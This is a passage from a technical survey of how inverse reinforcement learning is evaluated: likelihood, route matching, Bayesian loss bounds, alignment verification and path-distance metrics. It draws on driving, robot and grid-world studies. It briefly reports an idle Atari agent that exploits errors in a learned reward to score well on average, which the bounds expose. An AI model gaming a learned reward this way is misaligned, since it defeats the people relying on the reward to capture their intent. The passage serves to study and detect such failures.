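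Probabilities are still useful because some applications need more than the single best route. Ziebart and colleagues used them to predict a driver's destination from the first part of a trip. A destination becomes more probable if the route so far has been a sensible way to get there, and the scale of the costs affects how quickly its probability rises. *Navigate Like a Cabbie* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008), a companion study of 25 taxi drivers, predicted the next turn, the route and the destination.

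### Route matching in Google Maps

*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (Barnes et al., 2023) was the largest published test of IRL on real routes, at least when it appeared. Barnes and colleagues trained on 110 million trips and tested on 10 million, split by date within a two-week period, on a road graph with 200 million states. The average car trip was 9.7 km and crossed about 100 road segments. Because training on the whole world takes a lot of computation, they compared methods in nine metropolitan areas, from Syracuse to Manila, with 360,000 test trips.

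The researchers tried three forms of reward. The first is a linear function of features such as predicted travel time, distance and road surface. The second is a neural network. The third gives every link in the road graph its own weight, for a total of 360 million weights worldwide. The table shows some of the results for cars in the nine areas.

| Reward | Behaviour model | NLL | Exact route match |
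|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest predicted route | – | – | 40.3% |
| Fastest route plus hand-tuned penalties | – | – | 42.7% |
| Linear | Boltzmann-rational | 3.93 | 45.2% |
| Linear | Maximum entropy | 4.44 | 45.2% |
| One weight per link | Maximum entropy | 26.75 | 49.2% |
| Network plus one weight per link | Maximum entropy | 2.89 | 50.1% |

The reward with one weight per link has by far the worst NLL, yet a planner using it matches drivers' routes four percentage points more often than one using the linear reward. Barnes and colleagues don't explain the discrepancy. The likely reason, which also gave candidate A a bad score, is that the highest-reward route is often the one the driver took, but the model gives a tiny probability to some of the other routes people took. Route match matters more for Google because its service returns the best route under the learned reward instead of sampling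 from a distribution.

In the two linear rows, by contrast, switching the behaviour model (and refitting the weights to suit it) changed the NLL by half a unit but left the match rate the same. Barnes and colleagues also proposed an intermediate behaviour model, in which people weigh all possible routes for the next few steps and assume the best route from there on. A horizon of one step gives the Boltzmann-rational model and an unlimited horizon gives maximum entropy. A horizon of ten steps worked best, with a match rate of 50.3% for the richest reward.

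That gain is small, and the evidence for it is weak (p = 0.05 for cars and 0.12 for two-wheelers such as mopeds). The Boltzmann-rational model did better than maximum entropy on both measures for two-wheelers but worse for cars with the same reward, so neither standard behaviour model is right for all road users.

The researchers partly chose the scale of the costs. They tried three values of a temperature, which controls how random the modelled choices are, and in the worldwide model they fixed it at 30 for the linear weights and 10 for the per-link weights. Unlike the walker's costs, costs in a road network can't shrink freely. Drivers could in principle go round in circles, so paths have no maximum length, and the number of possible paths grows with length. If each junction offers three ways on, every extra link triples the number of paths, and a cost of c per link divides each path's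 weight by exp(c). The sum of the weights, Z, is then finite only if c is above about 1.1. Barnes and colleagues proved the general version of this condition and saw training become unstable when costs came close to zero.

The worldwide model matched 49.6% of routes, compared with 42.8% for the hand-tuned penalties. Its negative log-likelihood (NLL) was 8.19, nearly three times that of the best model in the nine areas, although it matched almost as many routes as that model. One would expect this if NLLs from different sets of trips are not comparable.

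The match rate can improve without the model learning more about what drivers want. In Nottingham, the map wrongly marked a road as private because of a gate that is never closed. The learned per-link weights canceled the error, which improved the routes but revealed nothing about anyone's preferences. The trips also came from people using Google Maps for navigation, so the match rate may partly measure agreement with directions the drivers were already following.

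### Turning a model's output into a route

Match rates don't need probabilities, but they need a rule for turning a model's output into a route. Kim, Kang and Sohn (2026), in *A Decision-Focused Neural Optimization Framework for Personalized Route Reproduction from Vehicle Trajectories*, had to choose such rules for several kinds of model. They used 131,792 trips from three districts of Seoul and kept a random fifth for testing. Their own method estimates each driver's perceived cost for each of 14,769 road links, then returns the route with the lowest total cost. They trained it to maximise overlap with the real routes, defined as the number of links in both routes divided by the number in at least one.

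Kim and colleagues' method reached an overlap of 0.67, compared with 0.53 for the best model that chooses from a list of candidate routes, 0.45 for adversarial IRL and 0.42 for recursive logit. But they calculated the overlap differently across models. For the models that use a list, they averaged it over ten candidates, weighted by probability. For adversarial IRL and recursive logit, they sampled thirty routes and kept the one closest to the real route, deliberately giving these models an advantage.

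In the walker example, the exact-match rate on held-out walks depends heavily on the scoring rule, even with the true cost function. Planning the lowest-cost route gives 70%, averaging over the model's route probabilities gives 52%, and taking the best of thirty samples gives 99%. The Seoul method's lead over adversarial IRL and recursive logit is convincing because the rule used favored those two models. Its lead over the models with a list of candidates is less convincing, because averaging lowers the score of any model that assigns probability to several routes.

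Route overlap can't determine the scale of the costs, so Kim and colleagues penalise costs that differ too much from measured travel times. Without this penalty, the overlap fell to 0.51. Scale alone can't explain the drop, so the penalty probably also kept the relative costs of different links realistic.

The paper also interprets the learned costs as the travel times drivers perceive. One driver took a route of 13.6 minutes when the fastest took 11.5, and the model estimates the perceived times at 17.7 minutes for the chosen route and 25.9 for the fastest. The recorded trip supports only the order of these estimates, because any pair with a lower time for the chosen route would have matched it equally well.

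### One score for the reward and the behaviour model

NLL tests a reward together with a behaviour model, including its assumed amount of noise, whereas a match rate tests the reward together with a planner. A bad NLL can therefore come from either the reward or the behaviour model, and an error in one can hide an error in the other. Suppose the evaluator assumes that the walker's choices are far noisier than they are, and so divides all costs by five. The true cost function then has an NLL of 0.99, and candidate A has 0.95. Candidate A scores better, although it is wrong, because its exaggerated penalty for mud offsets the exaggerated noise.

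In *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback*, Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues (2021) showed people pairs of videos of a robot serving a drink and asked them to show on a slider how strongly they preferred one to the other. A simpler version offered only three answers: the first, the second or about equal. To compare the two methods, they measured how well each learned reward predicted ten further slider answers, since this doesn't require knowing anyone's true preferences. They warn that if responses are very noisy, the model gives every slider position a reasonable probability, so wrong predictions lower the score only slightly. They also had to assume much more noise for real people than in their simulations, and took this as a sign that their model of the users might be inaccurate.

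In two experiments, with 18 and 14 people, the slider gave clearly better likelihoods than the three-way choice. But when participants rated the robot's best trajectory under each learned reward, the ratings did not differ significantly, and in the first experiment the three-way choice scored slightly higher. With so few people, the experiments could have missed a modest difference in the ratings, but the better likelihoods were not enough to show that the robot behaved better.

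A wrong behaviour model can also make a false reward score better than the true one. On the three equally good roads in the earlier example, Boltzmann-rational drivers take the separate road half the time and each of the others a quarter of the time. An evaluator who assumes maximum entropy can reproduce these shares exactly by lowering the separate road's cost by 0.69 (ln 2). The false costs give an NLL of 1.04, the lowest possible, while the true, equal costs give 1.10. Skalse and Abate's result on slightly wrong discount factors is a more serious case of the same problem.

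More data won't correct this. The expected NLL on new trips has two parts:

expected NLL = H(P) + Σ P(ζ) log[P(ζ) / Q(ζ)]

Here P gives the demonstrator's path probabilities and Q the model's. The first part, H(P), is the entropy of the demonstrator's choices, which no model can reduce. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero only if the model's probabilities are exactly right. For the walker's 7, 2 and 1 walks, the entropy is 0.80, so the true cost function's NLL is within 0.01 of the minimum. For real drivers nobody knows the entropy, so an NLL of 2.89 might be nearly perfect or leave a lot of room for improvement.

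*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves that when the reward is a weighted sum of d features, the avoidable part of the divergence falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations. The avoidable part is the excess over the lowest divergence achievable with those features. If the behaviour model is right and each action has only one possible outcome, the average excess for large n is about d/(2n). For 22 features and the roughly 1,850 training trips in Pittsburgh, that would be about 0.006. This is negligible next to the gap of 1.06 between the two behaviour models, so in a study like that one the assumptions matter far more than the number of trips.

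The paper proves the same rate for the squared error in the reward's weights, and shows that in this favourable case no method can do substantially better. However, it counts error in each combination of weights according to how much that combination affects the modelled behaviour, and ignores combinations that have no effect. The guarantees also hold when the behaviour model is wrong, but the weights then converge on whichever values predict best. In the three-road example, more trips would only make the evaluator more certain that the separate road's cost is 0.69 lower.

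A model can even predict well without a reward. Behavioural cloning fits the probability of each action directly from the demonstrations, without a planner and without modelling what the driver wants. The first section's recipe turns any such policy into a reward function by using the logarithm of each action's probability as the reward. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* shows that fitting policies by maximum likelihood is the same problem as IRL with rewards of this form. This is because exp(R) then sums to 1 over the actions in each state, so V is zero everywhere and the behaviour model returns the original policy. Each held-out trip therefore has the same probability under the policy as under the reward made from it, so the two have the same NLL on that road network.

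Tran and colleagues treat held-out trips as evidence of how well a model predicts route choices for the same population on the same network. A driver who avoids a toll road may dislike paying or may have a child to drop off elsewhere, and a flexible reward can fit the choice in either case. To test whether a model has recovered the driver's preferences, they want either data generated from a known reward or an actual intervention, such as a new toll or a closed road.

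## Bounding the lost value when the true reward is unknown

Expected value difference (EVD) measures how much value a policy loses, but calculating it requires the true reward. Held-out likelihood doesn't require the true reward, but it doesn't measure that loss. Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed calculating the EVD under many reward functions that could explain the demonstrations and reporting an upper bound that few of the resulting values exceed. One of their examples is a hospital robot that has learned from demonstrations how to lift a patient out of bed. If the bound on its loss is too high, the robot can ask for more demonstrations before anyone relies on it.

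### From demonstrations to a bound

The reward functions come from Bayesian IRL, which Ramachandran and Amir introduced in 2007. Instead of returning a single reward function, it gives a probability distribution over all those under consideration. It starts from a prior P(R), which expresses what the evaluator believes before seeing the demonstrations D, and updates it by Bayes' rule to a posterior:

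P(R | D) ∝ P(D | R) P(R)

The likelihood P(D | R) depends on the behaviour model. Brown and Niekum use the Boltzmann-rational model, in which each demonstrated action a in a state s contributes a factor of

exp[cQ(s, a)] / Σ exp[cQ(s, b)]

Here Q(s, a) is the highest average return possible under R after taking action a in state s, and the sum runs over every action b available in s. The evaluator chooses c, the assumed reliability of the demonstrator. At c = 0 the demonstrator acts at random, and mistakes become rarer as c grows.

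There are infinitely many possible reward functions, so Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) is used to draw samples from the posterior. The algorithm takes small random steps through the possible reward weights, accepting every step to a more probable reward function and some steps to less probable ones. In the long run, it visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability. Every step requires solving the planning problem again to find Q. Brown and Niekum consider only weights whose absolute values add up to 1, because scaling a reward up would otherwise make its EVD arbitrarily large.

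For each sampled reward Rᵢ, the computer calculates the loss of the policy π under evaluation,

Zᵢ = V(πᵢ*; Rᵢ) − V(π; Rᵢ)

where πᵢ* is the best policy for Rᵢ. The policy π can come from anywhere, including another IRL method or an engineer's own rules. The bound is a high quantile of the losses, known in finance as the value at risk (VaR):

VaR_α = the smallest z for which P(Z ≤ z) ≥ α

With α = 0.95, the policy loses no more than this amount under 95% of the posterior.

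The last step allows for the limited number of samples. If there are N of them, the number that fall below the true quantile has a binomial distribution, with mean Nα and variance Nα(1 − α). Instead of the loss 95% of the way up the sorted list, Brown and Niekum therefore take one slightly higher, the k-th smallest, where k is

Nα + 1.645 √(Nα(1 − α)) − ½

rounded up. The factor 1.645 gives roughly 95% confidence. Their grid-world runs kept about 495 samples, for which the formula selects the 478th smallest loss instead of the 471st. This confidence level covers only the error from having 495 samples instead of infinitely many. It doesn't cover the possibility that the posterior itself is wrong.

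### Grid worlds and a highway

Brown and Niekum tested the bound on 200 random grids of 9 × 9 cells with eight types of terrain. They gave each terrain a random weight, calculated the best policy and used it to produce demonstrations of 100 steps. The policy under evaluation came from an older IRL algorithm by Abbeel and Ng. For comparison, they calculated a bound by Syed and Schapire that also applies to this algorithm. This bound relies only on how quickly the average features of the demonstrations approach their long-run values.

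| Bound on the loss | 1 demonstration | 5 demonstrations | 9 demonstrations | Share of worlds where it held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% value at risk | 0.94 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 98% |
| 99% value at risk | 1.14 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 100% |
| Syed and Schapire | 142.59 | 63.77 | 47.53 | 100% |

The rewards of two cells in these worlds can differ by at most 1, and the discount factor is 0.9, so no policy can lose more than 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. The older bound does not improve on this limit until there are more than 200 demonstrations. It needs 23,146 demonstrations to reach a bound of 0.94, which the new method achieves with one.

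A second comparison uses the behavior of both the policy and the demonstrator. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, the policy's loss relative to the demonstrator is the sum of each weight times the difference in that feature's average total. When the absolute weights sum to 1, the worst case puts all the weight on the feature with the largest difference, so that difference is the bound. This bound never failed in the main grid-world experiment, but it was much looser than the value at risk. Brown and Niekum also tested policies with deliberate mistakes added. In that test, the value at risk was often four times tighter than this bound, but with only one demonstration, every bound except the 99% value at risk became less reliable as the mistakes increased.

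The two bounds gave different rankings in a driving simulator, where the car had to change lanes to avoid slower traffic. The only data were 100 steps of safe driving with random lane changes. Averages over 20 repeats were as follows.

| Policy | Collisions | 95% value at risk | Feature-difference bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids cars, prefers the right lane | 0 | 0.85 | 5.51 |
| Stays on the road, ignores cars | 13.65 | 1.09 | 1.93 |
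| Stays on the road, tries to hit cars | 42.75 | 2.44 | 4.11 |

The feature-difference bound ranks the safe driver last because that driver stays in one lane, while the demonstrator used all three. Bayesian IRL takes into account that the demonstrator could have hit cars but didn't, and it ranks the drivers correctly.

The grid worlds were a favourable test because the true weights came from the same uniform distribution as the prior, the algorithm knew the relevant features, and the demonstrator was as flawless as the chosen c = 100 implied. When Brown and Niekum made 20% of the demonstrated actions random, values of c above 1 and up to 10 still gave reliable bounds. With c = 50, the bound was often below the true loss because the method treated the random actions as deliberate choices.

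### Three routes and three wrong candidates

The bound can fail in a different way in the walker example. Suppose the evaluator considers only candidates A, B and C, gives each a prior of one third, and uses the ten walks as data. The NLLs from the previous section correspond to likelihoods of exp(−19.1), exp(−15.1) and exp(−13.5). With only three candidates, the evaluator can compute the posterior without sampling, by dividing each likelihood by their sum. This gives probabilities of 0.003 for A, 0.17 for B and 0.82 for C.

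| Route | Loss under A | Loss under B | Loss under C | 95% bound | True loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| S | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| M | 14 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The bound for the muddy route M is 1, although its true loss is 2, so M looks as safe as N and safer than S. The arithmetic is correct, but the bound is too low because the true cost function is not among the candidates. If the evaluator adds it as a fourth candidate with the same prior as the others, its posterior probability is 99.5%, and the bounds for N, S and M become 0, 1 and 2, which are their true losses.

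Collecting more walks doesn't help if the true cost isn't among the candidates. With 100 walks in the same proportions, C's probability is almost 1, so the bound for S falls to 0 even though S still loses 1. Raising the quantile to 99% doesn't change the bound for M, because A, the only candidate under which mud has a very high cost, has a probability of 0.3%.

The assumed noise level matters as much as the list of candidates. If the evaluator believes the walker's choices are five times noisier, the single muddy walk is weaker evidence against A, so A's probability rises to 0.75. The bounds are then 1 for N, 2 for S and 14 for M. All three are valid and in the right order, even though the noise level is wrong and the true cost is still missing from the list.

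The cruder feature-difference bound puts M, N and S in the right order here, but it is loose. The ten walks average 11.8 m, 0.6 m of mud and 0.7 bridge crossings, so M's largest difference is 5.4 m of mud. The walker's true weights add up to 2 instead of 1, so M's bound doubles to 10.8. The same calculation gives 1.2 for N and 2.4 for S. All three bounds are above the true losses, but they limit only the loss relative to the walker's own average, not the best route. If her whole cost were 2 per bridge crossing, N would lose 2 compared with the best route, more than its bound of 1.2.

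### Bounds from ranked gameplay

Solving a planning problem for every sample is impractical in large environments. For an Atari game, a single sample would take more than ten hours. Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, avoided this by learning from ranked demonstrations. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of pairwise choices, the probability that someone prefers clip j to clip i is

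exp[βR(j)] / (exp[βR(i)] + exp[βR(j)])

where R(j) is the total reward in clip j and β sets the noise. This formula needs no planner. The reward is a weighted sum of 64 features that a neural network has already learned, so a laptop can draw 100,000 samples in about five minutes. They put a lower bound on the policy's return instead of an upper bound on its loss, which avoids having to find the best policy for every sample.

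One experiment tested whether the bound could expose a policy that exploits errors in the learned reward. In the shooting game Beam Rider, an agent that does nothing survives until the emulator stops after almost 100,000 steps, and its game score is 0. Its average return under the posterior was 102.5, so an evaluator looking only at the average would have chosen it over the best of four partly trained agents, which averaged 57.6. But the 5% quantile of the idle agent's return was −1,557, compared with 31.5 for the trained agent.

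The results for Breakout, in which the player breaks layers of bricks with a ball, were less clear. An agent that never released the ball had a 5% quantile of 1.0, higher than the 0.5 of a weak agent that scored some points. The best agent had a game score of 401 but a quantile of −370. The demonstrators had scored 32 at most and never reached the top bricks, so the data did not show whether hitting those bricks was good. Brown and colleagues then added one game by the idle agent to the bottom of the ranking and one by the best agent to the top. The two agents' quantiles changed to −13.5 and 289, respectively.

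### Testing a finished agent

Sometimes the question is only whether an existing robot is good enough. Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020), in *Value Alignment Verification*, looked for the shortest test that can answer it, which they compare to a driving test. They call a policy ε-value aligned if its loss under the human's reward is at most ε from every state. For ε = 0, they derive a sufficient condition on the robot's reward weights w′. For every state s, every best action a and every inferior action b, it requires

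w′ · [Φ(s, a) − Φ(s, b)] > 0

where Φ(s, a) lists the average discounted feature totals after taking action a and then following the human's best policy. If all these inequalities hold, everything that is optimal for the robot is also optimal for the human. Many of the inequalities are redundant, so the test can be short. For the walker, it is enough to ask whether the robot prefers N to S and N to M. Candidate C fails the first question and B the second, while A passes both despite its exaggerated cost of mud.

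This proof requires a robot that acts optimally for its own reward and shares the human's features, and a human who knows the true reward. When the human can only state preferences, the method has to infer the reward before it can build a test. In a driving simulator with artificial humans, the best tests classified every reward function correctly, and one of them had only six questions. A pilot study with real people's preferences produced a test that was right 72% of the time.

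### Deciding when to stop collecting demonstrations

Trinh, Chen and Brown (2022), in *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use the loss bound as a stopping rule. After each demonstration, the robot recalculates the bound and stops asking once it falls below a threshold. They express the loss as a share of the gap between the best policy and a random one:

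normalised EVD = [V(π*; R) − V(π; R)] / [V(π*; R) − V(random; R)]

This makes the threshold independent of the reward's scale. Under the walker's true costs, choosing a route at random loses 1 on average, so S scores 1 and M scores 2, which is twice as bad as random.

In simulations, the rule was nearly always right about when the loss had fallen below the threshold. It was about as accurate as a simpler rule that requires the robot's policy to match held-out demonstrations, but needed fewer demonstrations. The older theoretical bounds would have required between 65,000 and 3.7 million demonstrations, depending on the bound and the threshold. The rule wrongly declared the demonstrations sufficient less than 5% of the time until about a fifth of the demonstrated actions were suboptimal.

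Eleven people then taught a simulated robot in a grid world and on a road. The robot stopped after seeing demonstrations in 22% and 25% of the states, compared with 45–69% for two simpler stopping rules. Participants rated its final behaviour slightly higher, but the difference was not significant. Both environments were small, the robot already knew their features, and people made mistakes on only 14% and 8% of their demonstrations.

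A robot can also choose where to ask for help. Trinh and colleagues had it request a demonstration in the state with the highest bound on its loss, which cut the number of states it needed by about 13%. Bajgar and colleagues object that a high loss from one state may be due to a bad decision much later on the path. They instead choose the start state whose demonstration should reveal most about the loss from individual decisions, and continue until the posterior probability of a loss below ε is at least 1 − δ. They prove that this takes a finite number of queries on average, but their upper bound is about 1.5 trillion for a grid of 100 cells with four actions, a discount factor of 0.9, β = 4 and ε = δ = 0.1. In their experiments on grids of this size with two start states, a variant of the method met this stopping condition within 50 queries.

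Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, bound the lost value without a prior. They construct a region around the estimated reward weights that contains the true weights with high probability. They then show that the loss in any available environment is at most the squared size of this region times a factor that measures how much that environment depends on the poorly known weights. The method still assumes that the features and noise level are known, and parts of the bound depend on the unknown reward.

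### If the assumptions are wrong

A 95% bound holds with 95% probability only if the prior, the features and the behaviour model are right. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) explains that methods which track uncertainty estimate which of their hypotheses is correct, but don't check whether any of them is. If someone pushes a robot arm away because she wants more space, and the robot has no feature for distance from people, it will attribute the push to a feature it does have. It may then become more certain of a preference she doesn't hold, just as more walks make the evaluator more certain of C.

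Errors in the behaviour model are harder to rule out, and Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, conclude that even very mild ones can badly distort the inferred reward. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) proves a similar worst case, but its results for typical cases are more encouraging. Under additional assumptions, the error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the behaviour model, and in its experiments a better model of people consistently gave a better reward. These results are a good reason to improve behaviour models, but an evaluator can't use them to determine how wrong the current model is.

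The posterior can also be wrong because of the approximations that make it fast to compute. Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tested this on 100 random grids by counting how often the true reward of a state fell within an interval that should contain it 90% of the time. It did so 89% of the time with slow MCMC sampling and 90% with their own faster approximation, but only 52% with an earlier fast method called AVRIL. A loss bound based on such an overconfident posterior would probably be much too low. The new method also learned two Atari games from raw pixels, but they tested the intervals only on the small grids, where the prior and the behaviour model were right by design.

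Defenders of these bounds can reply that, even without a valid guarantee, they reveal policies whose value the data leave uncertain, such as the idle Beam Rider agent. This reply supports acting on a high bound more than trusting a low one. A high bound means that some reward function compatible with the data makes the policy look bad, which is worth investigating even if the probabilities are off. Sometimes it will be a false alarm, as with the best Breakout agent. It was also a false alarm in the grids of Bajgar and colleagues, where the truly optimal policy had an average return of −4 in the worst tenth of the posterior, compared with 62 for a policy designed to be cautious. The demonstrations covered at most 25 of the 64 cells, and the optimal policy was not designed to avoid the others. A few more demonstrations or rankings are usually enough to resolve such cases.

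A low bound is reassuring only if the model also fits the data. The evaluator in the walker example could have noticed a problem, because even C, the most probable candidate, has an NLL of 1.35 on the ten walks, which is worse than the 1.10 from guessing uniformly among the routes. But a good fit doesn't prove that the bound is valid. On the three equally good roads in the previous section, the wrong behaviour model fitted the drivers' choices perfectly with a false cost. An evaluator who used that model would get a loss bound close to 0.69 for two roads whose true loss is zero.

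## Likelihood and path distance on learned urban cost maps

Route matching works for taxis because two drivers can take exactly the same roads, but no two paths across open ground are identical. A robot that crosses a square 10 cm to the left of where a person drove hasn't failed, even though its path doesn't match the person's. Researchers who learn cost maps for robots therefore often measure the distance between the two paths and report it alongside the negative log-likelihood (NLL).

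### The modified Hausdorff distance

A common choice is the modified Hausdorff distance (MHD). Take two paths A and B, each recorded as a list of points. The average distance from a point of A to the nearest point of B is

d(A → B) = (1/n) Σ min over b in B of |a − b|

where the sum runs over the n points a of A. The MHD is the larger of this average and the same average in the other direction:

MHD(A, B) = max[d(A → B), d(B → A)]

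Measuring the average distance only from a path to N isn't enough. A path that stops after the first metre of N lies entirely on N, so its average distance to N is 0, although most of N is far away from it.

The formula comes from image processing. In *A modified Hausdorff distance for object matching*, Dubuisson and Jain (1994) compared 24 distances between sets of edge points for deciding whether two objects have similar outlines. The ordinary Hausdorff distance takes the largest nearest-point distance instead of the average, so a single stray point can determine the result. The survey *Distance Between Sets* (2018) reports that the modified version did best in Dubuisson and Jain's experiments.

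Suppose the points on the walker's routes are close together and evenly spaced. Route N has two 2 m legs, whose points are on average 1 m from M, and an 8 m leg that is 2 m from M. The average from N to M is (4 × 1 + 8 × 2)/12 = 1.67 m. The average from M to N is 1.5 m, so the MHD is 1.67 m. The same calculation gives 2.02 m for M and S, and 2.53 m for N and S. The table shows the average MHD between each candidate's planned route and the ten held-out walks, next to the earlier scores.

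| Candidate | Planned route | Value lost | NLL | Average MHD to the walks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | N | 0 | 1.91 | 0.67 m |
| B | M | 2 | 1.51 | 1.57 m |
| C | S | 1 | 1.35 | 1.97 m |

Each of the three metrics ranks the candidates in a different order. MHD ranks C last, although C loses less value than B, because S is across the field from the walker's usual route, with M in between. The distance between two routes need not reflect their difference in cost. If the southern detour were on the north side instead, just beyond the bridge, it could have the same length and cost, but C's MHD would be much lower.

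MHD also ignores the order and timing of the points, so walking N backwards gives a perfect score against N. Breuer, Termöhlen and colleagues (2020), in *openDD*, a collection of 84,774 paths of road users filmed by drone at seven roundabouts, define MHD alongside a mean squared distance between positions at the same moment. A predicted car that follows the real path five seconds late does almost perfectly on MHD and badly on the other measure. (The discrete Fréchet distance is a compromise, which respects the order of the points but not their exact timing.)

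### From pedestrians to cost maps

Kitani, Ziebart and colleagues (2012), in *Activity Forecasting*, used both NLL and MHD to test costs learned from 92 surveillance videos of pedestrians walking to a car, leaving one or passing through. The cost of a spot on the ground was a weighted sum of features such as pavement, grass and distance to a building, with the weights fitted using the maximum entropy model. The model's NLL was 1.59 per step, compared with 1.94 for a model that looks only one step ahead and 2.20 for a random walk. The random walk's NLL equals ln 9, the value for uniform guessing among nine moves.

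They added MHD as a physical measure of the error. For each real path, they sampled 5,000 paths from the model and averaged the distances. Unlike the formula above, their version lets each point be matched only with points within 15 time steps of it. A window of zero would compare positions at the same moment. They measured distances in pixels on the ground plane and divided by the length of the path. Later papers that cite them for MHD don't all calculate the same quantity. *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (2024) defines the distance between two points as a weighted sum of three factors, and the researchers adjusted the weights until the results agreed with their own sense of which paths were similar.

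Averaging over sampled paths also favors overconfident models, as EVD does with stochastic policies. If the walker model picks routes with maximum entropy probabilities, the average MHD to the ten walks is 1.07 m under the true cost function and 1.02 m under candidate A, so A scores better than the true function. Doubling the true costs improves the score to 0.84 m. This happens because each route's average distance to the real walks is fixed, and the score is the average of these distances weighted by the model's route probabilities. Always choosing N gives the best possible score, 0.67 m, but an infinite NLL.

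### Learned cost maps in Milton Keynes

Wulfmeier, Wang and Posner (2016), in *Watch This*, applied maximum entropy IRL with neural networks to a much larger set of demonstrations. Thirteen people drove a converted golf cart along footpaths and cycle lanes in Milton Keynes, England, over a year. The team extracted over 25,000 trajectories of about 15 m each from more than 120 km of driving. The study reported an unusual number of different scores for the same cost maps.

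The cart carried two LIDAR scanners, which measure distances with laser pulses. The researchers divided the ground around it into a 100 × 100 grid of 25 cm cells and recorded the mean and variance of the laser points' heights in each cell, along with whether the cell was visible to the scanners. A network turned these three numbers into a cost for each cell, and the researchers compared three designs for it. The standard network uses only ordinary convolutions, which combine each cell with its neighbours. The pooling network also summarises blocks of cells, which makes it less sensitive to exactly where a feature is. The multi-scale network does both in parallel and combines the results.

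The fourth cost map was the hand-made one that the group's vehicles already used. It treats cells with large height variance as obstacles, enlarges every obstacle by the vehicle's radius, and marks areas without scanner data as undrivable.

Wulfmeier and colleagues set aside a random 5% of the trajectories and calculated both metrics on 1,000 of them. For MHD, they sampled ten paths for each trajectory. The last column of the table comes from a separate check, explained below.

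| Cost map | NLL | MHD | Drivable paths rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-scale network | 65.39 | 0.200 | 21% |
| Standard network | 69.35 | 0.221 | 47% |
| Pooling network | 69.73 | 0.230 | 100% |
| Hand-made | 78.13 | 0.284 | 44% |

The NLLs are totals for whole paths. A 15 m path takes about 60 steps of one cell, so the multi-scale network's 65.39 is about 1.1 per step, or a probability of about a third for a typical step. The hand-made map's 78.13 corresponds to 27%. The MHD figures are harder to interpret because the paper gives no units and cites Kitani and colleagues for the metric. The 0.200 could be in metres, in cells or divided by path length, so the figures are only safe for comparing the maps.

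These comparisons favour the networks. They were trained to maximise the likelihood of demonstrations, and NLL measures the same kind of score. Nobody fitted the hand-made map to the demonstrations, and the paper doesn't mention adjusting its scale. As with the walker's candidate A, multiplying the map's costs by a suitable number might have improved its NLL a lot, and its MHD too, since the ten sampled paths also depend on the scale.

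### Drivable and undrivable paths

There are no true costs for Milton Keynes, but Wulfmeier and colleagues knew that the cart had driven every recorded path without a collision. A useful cost map should distinguish drivable paths like these from undrivable ones. The drivers had supplied no undrivable paths, so the researchers made artificial paths that ran into obstacles, using the laser and camera data to make sure that each one would end in a collision.

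They classified a path as undrivable if its cost exceeded a threshold. A false positive is a collision path classified as drivable, and a false negative is a drivable path classified as undrivable. They set the threshold for each map low enough to eliminate false positives, and then counted the false negatives.

The result disagrees sharply with the other two metrics. The standard and pooling networks are almost tied on NLL and MHD, but the standard network rejects 47% of the drivable paths and the pooling network rejects all of them, so a vehicle using the pooling network with this threshold could never move. The hand-made map, which is clearly the worst on NLL and MHD, rejects slightly fewer drivable paths than the standard network. The researchers didn't see the problem by looking at the maps either. They thought the pooling network produced smoother and more sensible costs than the standard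 one in areas with few laser points.

Part of the explanation is that NLL and MHD compare paths within one scene, while the classification applies the same threshold to all scenes. Suppose a network adds 10 to the cost of every path in one scene and nothing in another. The probabilities and sampled paths stay the same, but a threshold that works in the second scene may reject everything in the first. Multiplying every cost by the same constant, by contrast, changes NLL and sampled MHD but not the classification, because the threshold can change in proportion. This may be why the hand-made map does relatively well here.

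The other likely reason is that the collision paths cross ground that matters little for the other two scores. For example, there might be a pond in a corner of the walker's field, far from all three routes. None of the candidates has learned a higher cost for water, so a 10 m path through the pond costs 10 under each of them, less than any real route. A threshold that excludes the pond path also excludes all ten real walks. But the path doesn't lead to the goal, so it has no effect on any candidate's EVD, NLL or MHD.

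Training makes such gaps likely, because the maximum entropy method corrects a cell's reward only if the demonstrations visit it more or less often than the model expects. If neither the demonstrations nor the model's expected paths visit a cell, its cost depends on how much it resembles cells elsewhere. Wulfmeier, Rao and Posner (2016) describe a related error in *Incorporating Human Domain Knowledge into Large Scale Cost Function Learning*, a follow-up on the same data. All their learned maps showed imaginary obstacles beginning about 13 m from the vehicle, the length of their demonstrations. The planner sometimes explored beyond that distance, where there were no demonstrations, so training kept raising the cost there. Test paths of the same length would give little sign of this error.

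Because the threshold allows no false positives, the 100% figure depends entirely on the one collision path to which the map assigns the lowest cost. Wulfmeier and colleagues note that it was often easy to get false positives below 5%, but that eliminating the last ones greatly increased the number of rejected paths. The pooling network may therefore have failed on only a few obstacles. Dismissing those failures would still be dangerous, because a planner searches for low-cost paths and will find one through an obstacle if it exists.

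The false-positive rate of zero is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers chose the threshold to produce it. If a new collision path comes from the same source as the n existing ones, the chance that it has a lower cost than all of them, and so might pass, is 1/(n + 1), or about 1% for 100 paths. The paper doesn't give the number of artificial collision paths. The researchers also chose which obstacles these paths hit, and they may not be the ones a planner would run into.

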